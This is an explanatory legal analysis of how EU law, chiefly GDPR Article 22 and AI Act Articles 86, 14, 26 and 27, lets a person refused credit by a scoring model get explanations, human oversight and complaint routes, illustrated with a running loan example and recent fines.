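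Some explanations are even enough to overturn a decision on legal grounds, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out of their theory. If the reply showed that the lender had deducted points for ethnic origin, the applicant would not have to prove that she was likely to repay.

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021) argue in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* that the problem lies in giving everyone the same explanation. They compare a full explanation of a complex system to hundreds of hours of footage from a camera outside a bank, when an investigator needs only the three seconds in which a suspect walks past. Only the investigator knows which seconds matter, and often finds out only during the investigation. They therefore propose systems that people can explore by asking their own questions. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on people contesting real decisions,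 but it supports letting the applicant choose which counterfactuals to see.

### What legal experts thought of current explanations

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked legal experts whether the explanations current software produces would satisfy the GDPR (*The explanation dialogues*, 2025). They contacted about thirty specialists in the law on automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

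For the questionnaire, the experts imagined that they were legal advisers inside a bank. The bank's model, which the researchers had trained on real German credit data, was right about 81.5% of the time. The experts considered two customers whom it had refused as high-risk, one correctly and one by mistake. Each expert saw three kinds of explanation for both customers. One was always a chart of the factors that mattered across all customers, produced with a method called SHAP. The other two came from a list of three:

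- a SHAP chart for the individual customer
- a table of counterfactuals from a tool called DiCE
- a pair of rules from a tool called LORE, one for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision

Most of the experts found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand. They rated the chart about all customers worst because it had nothing to do with the person who was refused. One expert wrote that it did not seem possible to build a coherent argument on that chart. The experts disagreed about the individual SHAP charts and the LORE rules.

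The counterfactuals did somewhat better. In a small majority of the answers, the experts rated them suitable for contesting a decision. However, the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One noted that customers could use them to check that the bank had entered their data correctly. Another thought they would make customers happy by telling them how to improve their creditworthiness, but saw no way to assess discrimination with them. This agrees with the loan example, where a counterfactual can point to the false entry but not to an unlawful rule.

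In the interviews, some experts wanted the bank to justify its decision by showing that it was lawful, as well as explain how the model had reached it. One expert wrote that "it's a matter of model, not the result," and the experts' assessments differed little between correct and incorrect refusals.

State and colleagues recommend combining general information about the model with information about the individual case, adding plain text to charts, and letting people click through to more detail. Their sample was very small, and only six people assessed the counterfactuals. The participants were lawyers considering an imaginary bank, which the researchers assumed to be honest. Bank customers might find some explanations easier and others harder than the lawyers did. Still, if specialists in this area of law struggle with a SHAP chart, a lender would be unwise to assume that sending one to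 an applicant fulfils its duty.

### Fines for missing explanations

Two German authorities have fined financial companies that failed to explain automated refusals of credit cards. The Berlin authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000 in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank's software had rejected a customer with a good credit history and a high income, and the customer then asked why. The database lists breaches of Articles 5(1)(a) (the transparency principle), 15(1)(h) and 22(3).

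The Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) imposed a larger fine in 2025. Its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that an unnamed financial company had to pay €492,000. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing. When they asked why, the company did not give them sufficient information.

The authority's annual report, HmbBfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, bases the decision on the duties to inform people under Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g) and the right of access under Article 15(1)(h), each together with the requirement in Article 12(1) to communicate clearly. The company's replies had been so general that the customers could not follow the decisions. In the authority's view, a controller must explain its criteria in an understandable way when it collects the data and, if the person asks, must also explain which factors were decisive in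 her case. It considers that she cannot use her rights under Article 22(3) without these explanations. The Court of Justice had drawn the same link between explanation and contestation in February.

The authority fined the company for giving customers poor information, not for automating its decisions or refusing good customers. The authority does not report that anyone had to reconsider the applications. A fine like this gives other lenders a reason to improve their letters, but the customers still had to contest the refusals or apply again. The fine was far below the legal maximum for breaches of these rights, which is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority had reduced it considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures, and the company accepted it.

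More cases may follow. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, describes growing pressure from regulators and civil society groups over opaque credit scoring.

The Hamburg case also suggests that lenders can often explain a refusal without revealing trade secrets about their models, though one company's example doesn't prove that every lender could. The company and the authority worked out new wording for its refusals that lets applicants understand the decision and, in the authority's view, still protects the company's legitimate secrets.

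## What does the AI Act give the person affected?

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation (Article 86), requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk AI system on them (Article 26(11)), and lets anyone complain to an authority about a breach of the Act (Article 85). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human takes a real part, but it gives no right to have a decision reviewed or reversed. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems without mentioning Article 86, so it is unclear whether people can use the right to an explanation yet.

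### Which decisions Article 86 covers

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a machine-learning model trained on past loans. The model also gives the applicant 390 points, and a loan officer with real discretion reads her file and the score before refusing her. Article 22 of the GDPR probably does not cover this refusal. Article 86 may cover it, under the conditions in the current text, which appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*:

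- A deployer took the decision on the basis of an AI system's output.
- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The words "on the basis of" leave open how much the score must have influenced the officer. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article does not contain that word. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) argue that Article 86 must reach further than Article 22, because otherwise it would add nothing. In their view, it covers any use of a system that by its nature can materially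 influence the outcome, including when an officer weighs the score against payslips and a phone call. This reading fits the wording of the article better than that of the recital, which is not binding.

Annex III lists uses of AI in biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only some uses in each area. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud, so an applicant rejected by a fraud filter could not rely on the credit entry. It also includes pricing and risk assessment for health and life insurance, but not for car insurance.

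A system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions (Article 6(3)). AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) warns that companies may use this exception to keep systems out of the high-risk category, which would leave people with no right to an explanation. Lenders would find this difficult because credit scoring is profiling, and Nizioł's *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) points out that a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. Wendehorst and Dorffner add that a deployer cannot escape Article 86 by arguing that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task, because the exception must already apply to the system as the provider supplies it.

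The condition about serious effects repeats the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, so a refused loan should meet it. The condition about harm depends on the applicant's own view, so she does not have to prove that the refusal infringed a fundamental right, such as non-discrimination or consumer protection. Nizioł concludes that Article 86 could apply to almost any decision made with a high-risk system, and to companies as well as individuals. But the credit entry in Annex III covers only natural persons, so a company refused a business loan would not benefit from this broad reading.

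EU or national law may also restrict the right (Article 86(2)). Dirutigliano and Baldini think secrecy can be justified when an explanation would endanger important public interests, such as counter-terrorism or the selection of taxpayers for audits.

### What the deployer must explain

The applicant can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for the reply, while the GDPR normally gives a controller one month.

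Information about the system's role is most useful when a human decides, because the applicant cannot otherwise know whether the officer relied on the score or ignored it. The lender might write:

> Our scoring model gave you 390 points. A loan officer read your file and made the decision. We treat a score below 400 as a strong reason to refuse, and the officer saw no reason to decide otherwise. The missed payment on your record lowered your score more than anything else.

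This reply would lead her to the false entry. A lender might prefer to mention only her "payment history", and could point out that the legislators removed the reference to input data from Parliament's version of the article. But under Recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and she would not learn from "payment history" that there was anything to correct.

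Scholars have tried to define the "main elements" more precisely. Nizioł borrows from Polish administrative law, under which a decision must state its legal basis, the outcome, and the factual and legal reasons. Dirutigliano and Baldini suggest the data that significantly influenced the decision, the role of the key features, the norms behind the decision, and the causes of the result. Nizioł's list suits a public agency, which needs legal authority for what it does and so owes a justification under the law, in the sense used earlier. It suits a private lender less well, because a lender may refuse a loan for any reason the law does not forbid and so owes an explanation instead.

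A lender may not know enough to explain its decision well. Only the deployer, here the lender, has a duty to explain, although the provider usually knows more about how the model works. Dirutigliano and Baldini, drawing on work by Simona Demková, object that Article 86 does not oblige the provider to help. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, but this may not be enough to explain one applicant's score. The lender would have to secure access to the missing information through its contract with the provider, and a small lender has little bargaining power.

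The problem is worse if the lender buys the score from a credit agency. Read literally, Article 86 might give the applicant no claim against either, because the agency runs the system but the lender takes the decision. The Court of Justice closed a similar gap in the GDPR in SCHUFA. Nizioł reasonably extends that judgment to Article 86, so that a score with a clear influence on the final decision would itself count as a decision, and the agency would have to explain it.

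### How Article 86 differs from Article 22

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 86 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | No meaningful involvement | Any amount, provided that the deployer decides on the basis of the system's output |
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | A high-risk AI system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Trigger | A legal or similarly significant effect | Such an effect, which the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
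| Who answers | The controller | The deployer |
| What is owed | Human intervention, a chance to express one's view and to contest the decision, if the controller relies on a contract or consent | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| Right to a changed decision | A right to reconsideration, but not to a particular result | None |

When the officer takes a real part in the decision, the applicant keeps a right to an explanation but loses the right to have somebody reconsider the refusal. If the lender replies that the missed payment lowered her score, Article 86 does not oblige the lender to read her bank statement. She would have to rely on another right, such as correction under Article 16 of the GDPR.

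A lender's failure to explain a refusal does not in itself make the refusal invalid. Dirutigliano and Baldini note that the AI Act regulates how organisations develop and use AI systems, and leaves the legality of individual decisions to other laws. Public authorities face a greater risk if they fail to explain a decision, because a court may annul an administrative decision that lacks reasons.

The applicant might claim damages for the missing explanation. According to Wendehorst and Dorffner, her loss would mainly be a reduced chance of challenging the refusal successfully. That would be hard for her to quantify, particularly without the explanation.

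### When Article 86 gives way to other EU law

Under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide it. The most important of these other laws is the GDPR. If the lender's software refuses the applicant without human involvement, she can get an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so she does not need Article 86.

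AlgoSoc argued in 2024 that Article 86 adds little after the SCHUFA judgment, which brought some partly automated decisions under the GDPR. Dirutigliano and Baldini initially see the GDPR and AI Act rights as complementary, but fear that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could displace Article 86 almost completely, since high-risk systems nearly always process personal data. They accept an exception for decisions with meaningful human involvement.

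That exception is large. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body that uses an algorithm to select people suspected of fraud, whom officials then investigate. The GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply here, because officials make the final decision. AlgoSoc also mentions systems that use no personal data, such as some tools for organising work, but these will rarely produce a decision about one identifiable person.

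The words "to the extent" also suggest that both laws can apply to the same case. If a lender relies strongly on an agency's score but an officer makes the final decision, the agency would owe the applicant an explanation of the score under the GDPR. The lender could still owe her an explanation under Article 86 of how the officer used the score.

Public authorities often have to give reasons for their decisions already, but Dirutigliano and Baldini think that this duty does not fully replace Article 86. An agency that refuses a benefit with the help of an Annex III system should therefore give its legal reasons and also describe what the system contributed.

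### Notice, complaints and access to documents

People can ask for an explanation of an AI system only if they know about it, so Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. For law enforcement, the EU's directive on data protection in policing governs what people must be told. The duty to give notice is broader than Article 86 because it does not depend on a serious effect and covers systems that only assist. However, Dirutigliano and Baldini point out that deployers need not tell people they have a right to an explanation.

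A lender that breaks the duty to give notice could also avoid requests under Article 86, because the applicant might suspect that the lender used AI but have no proof. Wendehorst and Dorffner would require the lender to say something about how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used a high-risk system, such as most lenders using one. They add that courts should not demand too much of the lender, because it is hard to prove that it did not use such a system.

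Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be the person affected, so a consumer body could complain about a large number of suspect loan refusals it has collected. The authority takes complaints into account when it supervises the market, but it does not decide whether an applicant should have got a loan. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt how far this counts as a remedy.

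For some systems, the complaint would go to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for enforcing parts of the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, put the Office in charge of many systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose AI model inside them. The Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can act on a complaint, order a company to explain its system, and fine it for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. If an employer buys a recruitment tool from an AI company, for example, a national authority supervises the employer.

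Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain information and documents that companies or authorities create or keep under the Act if they need them for their work. Under the amended article, these bodies ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass it on without undue delay. The public bodies keep any powers under other laws to approach companies directly.

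The applicant has no access to this documentation herself, but an equality body could use it to check whether the lender's model disadvantages a particular ethnic group. She could not tell this from an explanation of her own score.

### When the rules apply

The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The AI Act now applies in stages:

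| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance, penalties and the bodies that certify systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Provisions without a date of their own |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
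| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for high-risk systems covered by product law (Annex I) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III set out which systems are high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including human oversight. Article 26(11) is in Section 3, so lenders do not have to give notice until December 2027. Articles 77, 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the legislators did not postpone.

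On a literal reading of Article 113, which sets the dates, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. The legislators specified exactly which sections to postpone, and even exempted a single paragraph, Article 6(5), from the delay. Their reasons for the delay also have little to do with Article 86, because a lender does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant how an officer used her score. Anyone can look up the listed uses in Annex III, which is not part of Chapter III. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), an overview by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that the general date of 2 August 2026 stands and that the reform postpones only individual obligations and certain categories of system.

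The argument against this is that Article 86 requires a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 and so does not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, Article 86 would be in force but could not apply to any system. It would also be odd if a lender had to explain decisions made with its system before it could use the exception in Article 6(3) to show that the system was not high-risk. The law firm SZA says that the obligations of companies that provide or deploy high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 or August 2028, which fits this view, although its summary concerns the reform in general.

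The literal reading of Article 113 is the stronger one. A court could consult Annex III and Article 6 to determine what "high-risk" means without enforcing the duties in Chapter III early. But the applicant would still have to overcome the exemption for existing systems in Article 111(2).

### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after the date when the relevant part of Chapter III begins to apply. For Annex III systems, that date is 2 December 2027. Systems count as older if they were placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply even without such changes.

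If the lender put its scoring model into service in 2025 and never significantly changes the design, it could use the model indefinitely without coming under the rules for high-risk systems. A public agency could not, because providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The exemption also covers later copies of a system, because under Recital 39 of the amending regulation it depends on when the first unit of that type and model lawfully reached the EU market. A lender could therefore buy a scoring product in 2029 and still benefit from the exemption if the provider had first sold it in November 2027 and had not changed the design. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether retraining a model every year on new loans counts as a significant change in its design.

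This also affects the dispute about Article 86. Article 111(2) limits the application of "this Regulation", not just of Chapter III, and its word "operators" includes deployers. Every Annex III system in use in December 2026 is an older system in this sense. On the literal wording, Article 86 would then have nothing to apply to before December 2027, even if it is formally in force.

There is a good argument for reading the exemption more narrowly. Under Recital 39, the exemption is a grace period that spares providers from redesigning or recertifying products they already sell. Explaining a refusal requires neither, so this purpose does not justify withholding an explanation from the applicant. However, a court would have to depart from the words "this Regulation" to adopt the narrower reading. For now, an applicant would be safer also requesting her data and any available explanation under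 Article 15 of the GDPR than relying on Article 86 alone.

### How strong is the right likely to be?

BEUC, a federation of more than 40 European consumer organisations, argues for a strong reading of Article 86 in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It starts from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice interpreted the word "meaningful" by asking what people need the information for. BEUC would ask the same question under Article 86, which also uses that word.

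BEUC says people need the explanation to complain under Article 85 and to use other laws, such as those on discrimination or unfair commercial practices. The explanation should therefore help them recognise possible breaches of the AI Act, for example if the lender used biased data or had no effective human oversight. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short, fixed time if they believe they owe no explanation.

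The argument from purpose is persuasive, particularly since Recital 171 supports it, but it does not justify everything BEUC asks for. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and of one decision, and a lender could provide both without reporting how the provider tested its data. A right to "obtain" an explanation also suggests that the person has to ask for it. BEUC accepts that legislators may have to amend the Act if guidelines prove insufficient.

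Dirutigliano and Baldini are more pessimistic and expect courts and authorities to take several years to clarify what an explanation must contain. Without clear standards, an authority will find it hard to tell a good explanation from a poor one, and companies have little reason to choose more transparent models if they expect no penalty. Wendehorst and Dorffner consider it unsettled whether member states must create a separate penalty for breaches of Article 86.

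Guidance from the Commission could help, but Article 96, which lists the guidelines it must issue, does not mention Article 86. The July 2026 amendments added guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26 to the list, which could cover the duty to give notice, but not guidelines on Article 86. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further plans, including guidelines on how companies share responsibility along the AI value chain, which could clarify what a provider should tell a lender that has to explain a score.

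The Commission and the EDPB are also preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act fits with the GDPR. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS announced them for later that year. In June, *A view from Brussels* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a first draft could appear soon and a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines could help a refused applicant most by explaining Article 86(3), so that a lender cannot refer her to the GDPR for an explanation and then reply that the GDPR does not apply because an officer made the decision.

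## What does the AI Act require so that operators can intervene?

The AI Act relies mainly on the people who run a high-risk AI system to notice and correct its mistakes. The provider has to build the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to appoint competent staff to do so. This *human oversight* differs from human intervention under the GDPR because the affected person cannot demand it. If Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies, an applicant who is refused a loan can make the lender look at her case again, whereas the AI Act lets the lender's staff decide whether to intervene. None of the oversight duties gives her a claim, although some create records that can help her when she relies on another law. For credit scoring, the oversight duties apply from December 2027.

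Suppose the lender bought its machine-learning model from a software firm. The firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The model gives the applicant 390 points, partly because of the wrongly recorded missed payment, and a loan officer then decides on the application.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14 requires the software firm to design its model, including the interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. The firm can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the lender to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

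| Ability | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that the model is less accurate for people with short credit histories, and notices if refusals suddenly double |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The officer knows that seeing "390" first may discourage a proper look at the file |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer can see that the missed payment lowered the score more than anything else |
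| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can approve the loan despite the score |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | Staff can halt the scoring if a data supplier sends corrupted records |

Knowing the model's limits helps the officer spot faults that affect many applicants, but not a single false entry, which looks exactly like a true one. If the firm had warned that its model was unreliable for people like the applicant and the officer had ignored the warning, the applicant could argue that nobody had considered her case properly. But Article 14 does not entitle her to see the warning.

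Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, is harder to regulate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires providers only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will think a printed notice is enough. They argue that providers' measures must make over-reliance less likely, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. This is the better reading, since an overseer can know about automation bias and still follow the system's output every time.

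A provider could also make overseers too distrustful of the output. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the rule gives providers a reason to encourage doubt, for example by displaying warnings about the output's reliability. Officers might then override correct scores, harming the lender and applicants whom the model had rightly approved.

Interpreting the output includes judging whether a pattern is unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example of recruitment software whose provider promises that it will select people from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer has to decide whether this is discrimination or an effect of small numbers, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer can't decide this from the provider's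 threshold alone, because EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context.

The ability to override matters most to the applicant, because without it an officer could not give her the loan even after reading her bank statement. It also helps to settle how much authority a reviewer needs, which the GDPR leaves open. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", so an officer who may correct typing errors but not depart from the cut-off of 400 would probably have too little authority.

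However, the officer has no duty to use this power or to hear the applicant first. To catch the false entry, the officer would need to see which creditor reported it and be able to check it with that creditor or the applicant. Article 14 does not expressly require either. The power to stop the system would not help the applicant, because stopping it prevents further decisions but does not reopen old ones.

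A lender that meets these requirements can still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier base this on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the Court of Justice looked at how heavily the outcome depended on the score. The lender therefore cannot defeat the applicant's right to contest the decision merely by showing that it appointed a trained overseer.

### Two people for remote biometric identification

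*Remote biometric identification* means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Article 14(5) also prohibits deployers of these systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, two employees would each have to confirm the match before anyone turned the visitor away.

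The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Legislators can therefore remove the second check in areas where a mistake may do the most harm, since a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Another provision partly makes up for this when the police use an AI system to identify people from recorded material rather than live. *Article 26* of the AI Act bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. It also requires them to document each use in the police file. However, a check by one officer might be enough to meet the first requirement, and neither provision lets the person give their side before officers confirm the match.

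### Instructions for use

The lender can oversee the model only if the software firm gives it enough information. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it, the foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and the oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

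The applicant benefits indirectly. If she asks for an explanation under Article 86, the lender cannot easily reply that it does not know how the model works. The instructions may also show that the lender used the model in a way the firm had warned against.

Several of the most useful items in the instructions are conditional. The firm has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and a firm whose model has no explanation tool may have little to report on how to explain a score. The instructions are for the deployer, and Article 13 gives the applicant no right to read them.

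### Logs

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It does not list enabling a person to contest a decision as a purpose.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs for remote biometric identification to include at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified it. It has no such list for credit scoring. A log could show that the model ran normally on the day a loan was refused without recording that it counted a missed payment against the applicant, or that a loan officer looked at the file for forty seconds. Someone misidentified by a biometric system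 may therefore have better evidence to look for than someone refused a loan.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have the same duty for logs they control, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. A lender that is a financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance must instead keep the logs with its other financial records.

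Six months may be too short for somebody who needs time to discover the false entry, complain to the creditor and get a reply. The AI Act also gives her no access to the logs. If they contain her personal data, she can ask for a copy under Article 15 of the GDPR, so she should do this early.

### The lender's staff and data

Article 26(2) requires the lender to choose overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to act, and to give them "the necessary support". Support matters because an officer with the power to approve a loan may still lack the time to read the file. The lender remains free to organise its own resources, and the article does not limit the number of files per day.

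The AI Act formally makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the provider does not control working conditions at the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, training, workload, task complexity and interface design among the likely causes of the bias. They therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 as requiring deployers to enable awareness too, as far as they control the causes. The text supports this reading because Article 26(2) requires the people who oversee the system to have the necessary training, and an officer who has never heard of automation bias hardly meets that requirement.

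Article 4's broader duty to train staff has been weaker since July 2026. Providers and deployers of any AI system must support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on firms, particularly smaller ones. They did not change Article 26(2), so a lender cannot use the weaker Article 4 duty to excuse an untrained loan officer.

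An applicant who suspects that the officer simply followed the score will struggle to prove it. Laux and Ruschemeier write that one decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias and that testing a whole oversight process afterwards would be expensive. They expect experts to rely instead on documentation, such as the information that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. The applicant has only her own refusal to rely on, but an authority could obtain such evidence for hundreds of refusals.

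The lender must also ensure that the input data it controls are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. But a record of missed payments is relevant to a loan even if one entry is false. The duty to keep the applicant's own record accurate comes instead from the GDPR.

### Correcting the system

Some complaints reveal a fault in the model or its data supply rather than in one person's file. The lender must monitor the system according to its instructions. If the lender has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

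One wrong refusal would not normally trigger these duties. If the supplier had sent false payment data for a thousand customers, their complaints might give the lender reason to investigate the system, but Article 26 does not expressly require the lender to collect complaints or look for patterns in them. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules fulfil the monitoring duty by following those rules. This provision covers only "the monitoring obligation", so these institutions should still have to suspend a dangerous system.

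*Article 20* (Future of Life Institute) requires the software firm, as provider, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system if it has reason to consider that the system breaches the Act, and to inform the deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes, where applicable with the deployer that reported it, and inform the authorities. According to *Chapter IX*, a summary by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider must also collect and analyse data, some of which may come from deployers, on how its systems perform throughout their lifetime.

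A successful complaint could therefore protect future applicants, but these provisions do not require anyone to contact people the faulty system has already refused. Even if the firm corrected the model and the lender resumed using it, the applicant's refusal could stand. She would have to learn of the correction and apply again, or contest the refusal under another law.

### Complaint arrangements in the impact assessment

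Before first using certain high-risk systems, deployers must assess how their use may affect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. It covers the lender, but not a private employer that buys a recruitment tool, unless the employer provides public services.

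The lender must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, and describe how it will carry out human oversight. It must also say what it will do if those risks occur, "including the arrangements for internal governance and complaint mechanisms". This requirement is the closest the oversight rules come to a procedure for contesting decisions.

Applicants would struggle to use the passage as a right. It presupposes some arrangement for complaints, but it sets no deadline and does not require an independent reviewer or oblige the lender to change a wrong decision. The lender sends the results to the market surveillance authority, but Article 27 does not require it to show them to applicants. Still, if the lender told the authority that a trained officer answers every complaint within two weeks and an applicant waited three months, the authority could judge the lender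 against that promise.

The July 2026 amendments let deployers include or refer to relevant parts of the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may require. This saves work, and it could help applicants if it leads lenders to plan one complaints procedure for both laws. However, deployers could also complete their AI Act form mostly by referring to the data protection assessment.

### Standards and guidelines in late 2026

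Articles 12 to 14 are general, and the details are supposed to come from *harmonised standards*, technical specifications written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging, transparency and human oversight among the subjects on which the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards.

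All three were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The two bodies had published a standard on quality management, EN 18286. The draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the rules apply to credit scoring. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by June.

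To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed drafts to skip the formal vote if the consultation has a positive outcome. They will then address the comments only in the next version. This could matter for people affected by automated decisions, because the logging draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning so that an *authority or provider* can verify that it worked as intended. A consumer group that wants the logs to help people contest decisions might have to wait for the next version.

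One useful idea in the draft is that if a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to ensure that the logs last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. This might help someone who loses a house because of a wrongly refused loan, depending on how the final text defines irreversible harm.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standard on human oversight refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Firms would then have to update their methods as the evidence changes. This is sensible, though a small lender would need somebody to turn the research into instructions for its loan officers.

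The Commission must also issue guidelines on these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended list, which covers Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26 but not the impact assessment in Article 27. The list sets a deadline of August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law, but none for those on oversight. The Commission asked in 2025 what needed clarifying, and one reply, d.pia.lab's *EC consultation on High Risk AI* (2025), named the concept of a risk to fundamental rights. Article 14 also depends on that concept, because overseers are supposed to prevent or minimise such risks.

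### Do oversight duties shift blame to the staff?

Suppose the officer confirms the refusal and someone later discovers the false entry. The software firm can reply that its manual warned about automation bias, and the lender can reply that the officer was free to override the score. The officer now appears to be the person who failed, despite not having chosen the model, the data or the number of files to read each day. Critics of oversight duties object that such duties can protect companies in this way, and that a human overseer makes a poor system look safe.

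A 2025 report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, summarised by Riehle, found that efforts to reduce the risks of AI often rely heavily on human oversight, which may fail if operators trust the output too much or miss errors. Since many causes of automation bias lie in working conditions, blaming individual operators would often be unfair and useless.

Articles 14 and 26 place the legal duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the employee. If the officer had no time to read the file, the lender failed to give the "necessary support", and time stamps could help the officer prove it. Removing the oversight duty would give the officer less power to correct the score and no more protection from blame.

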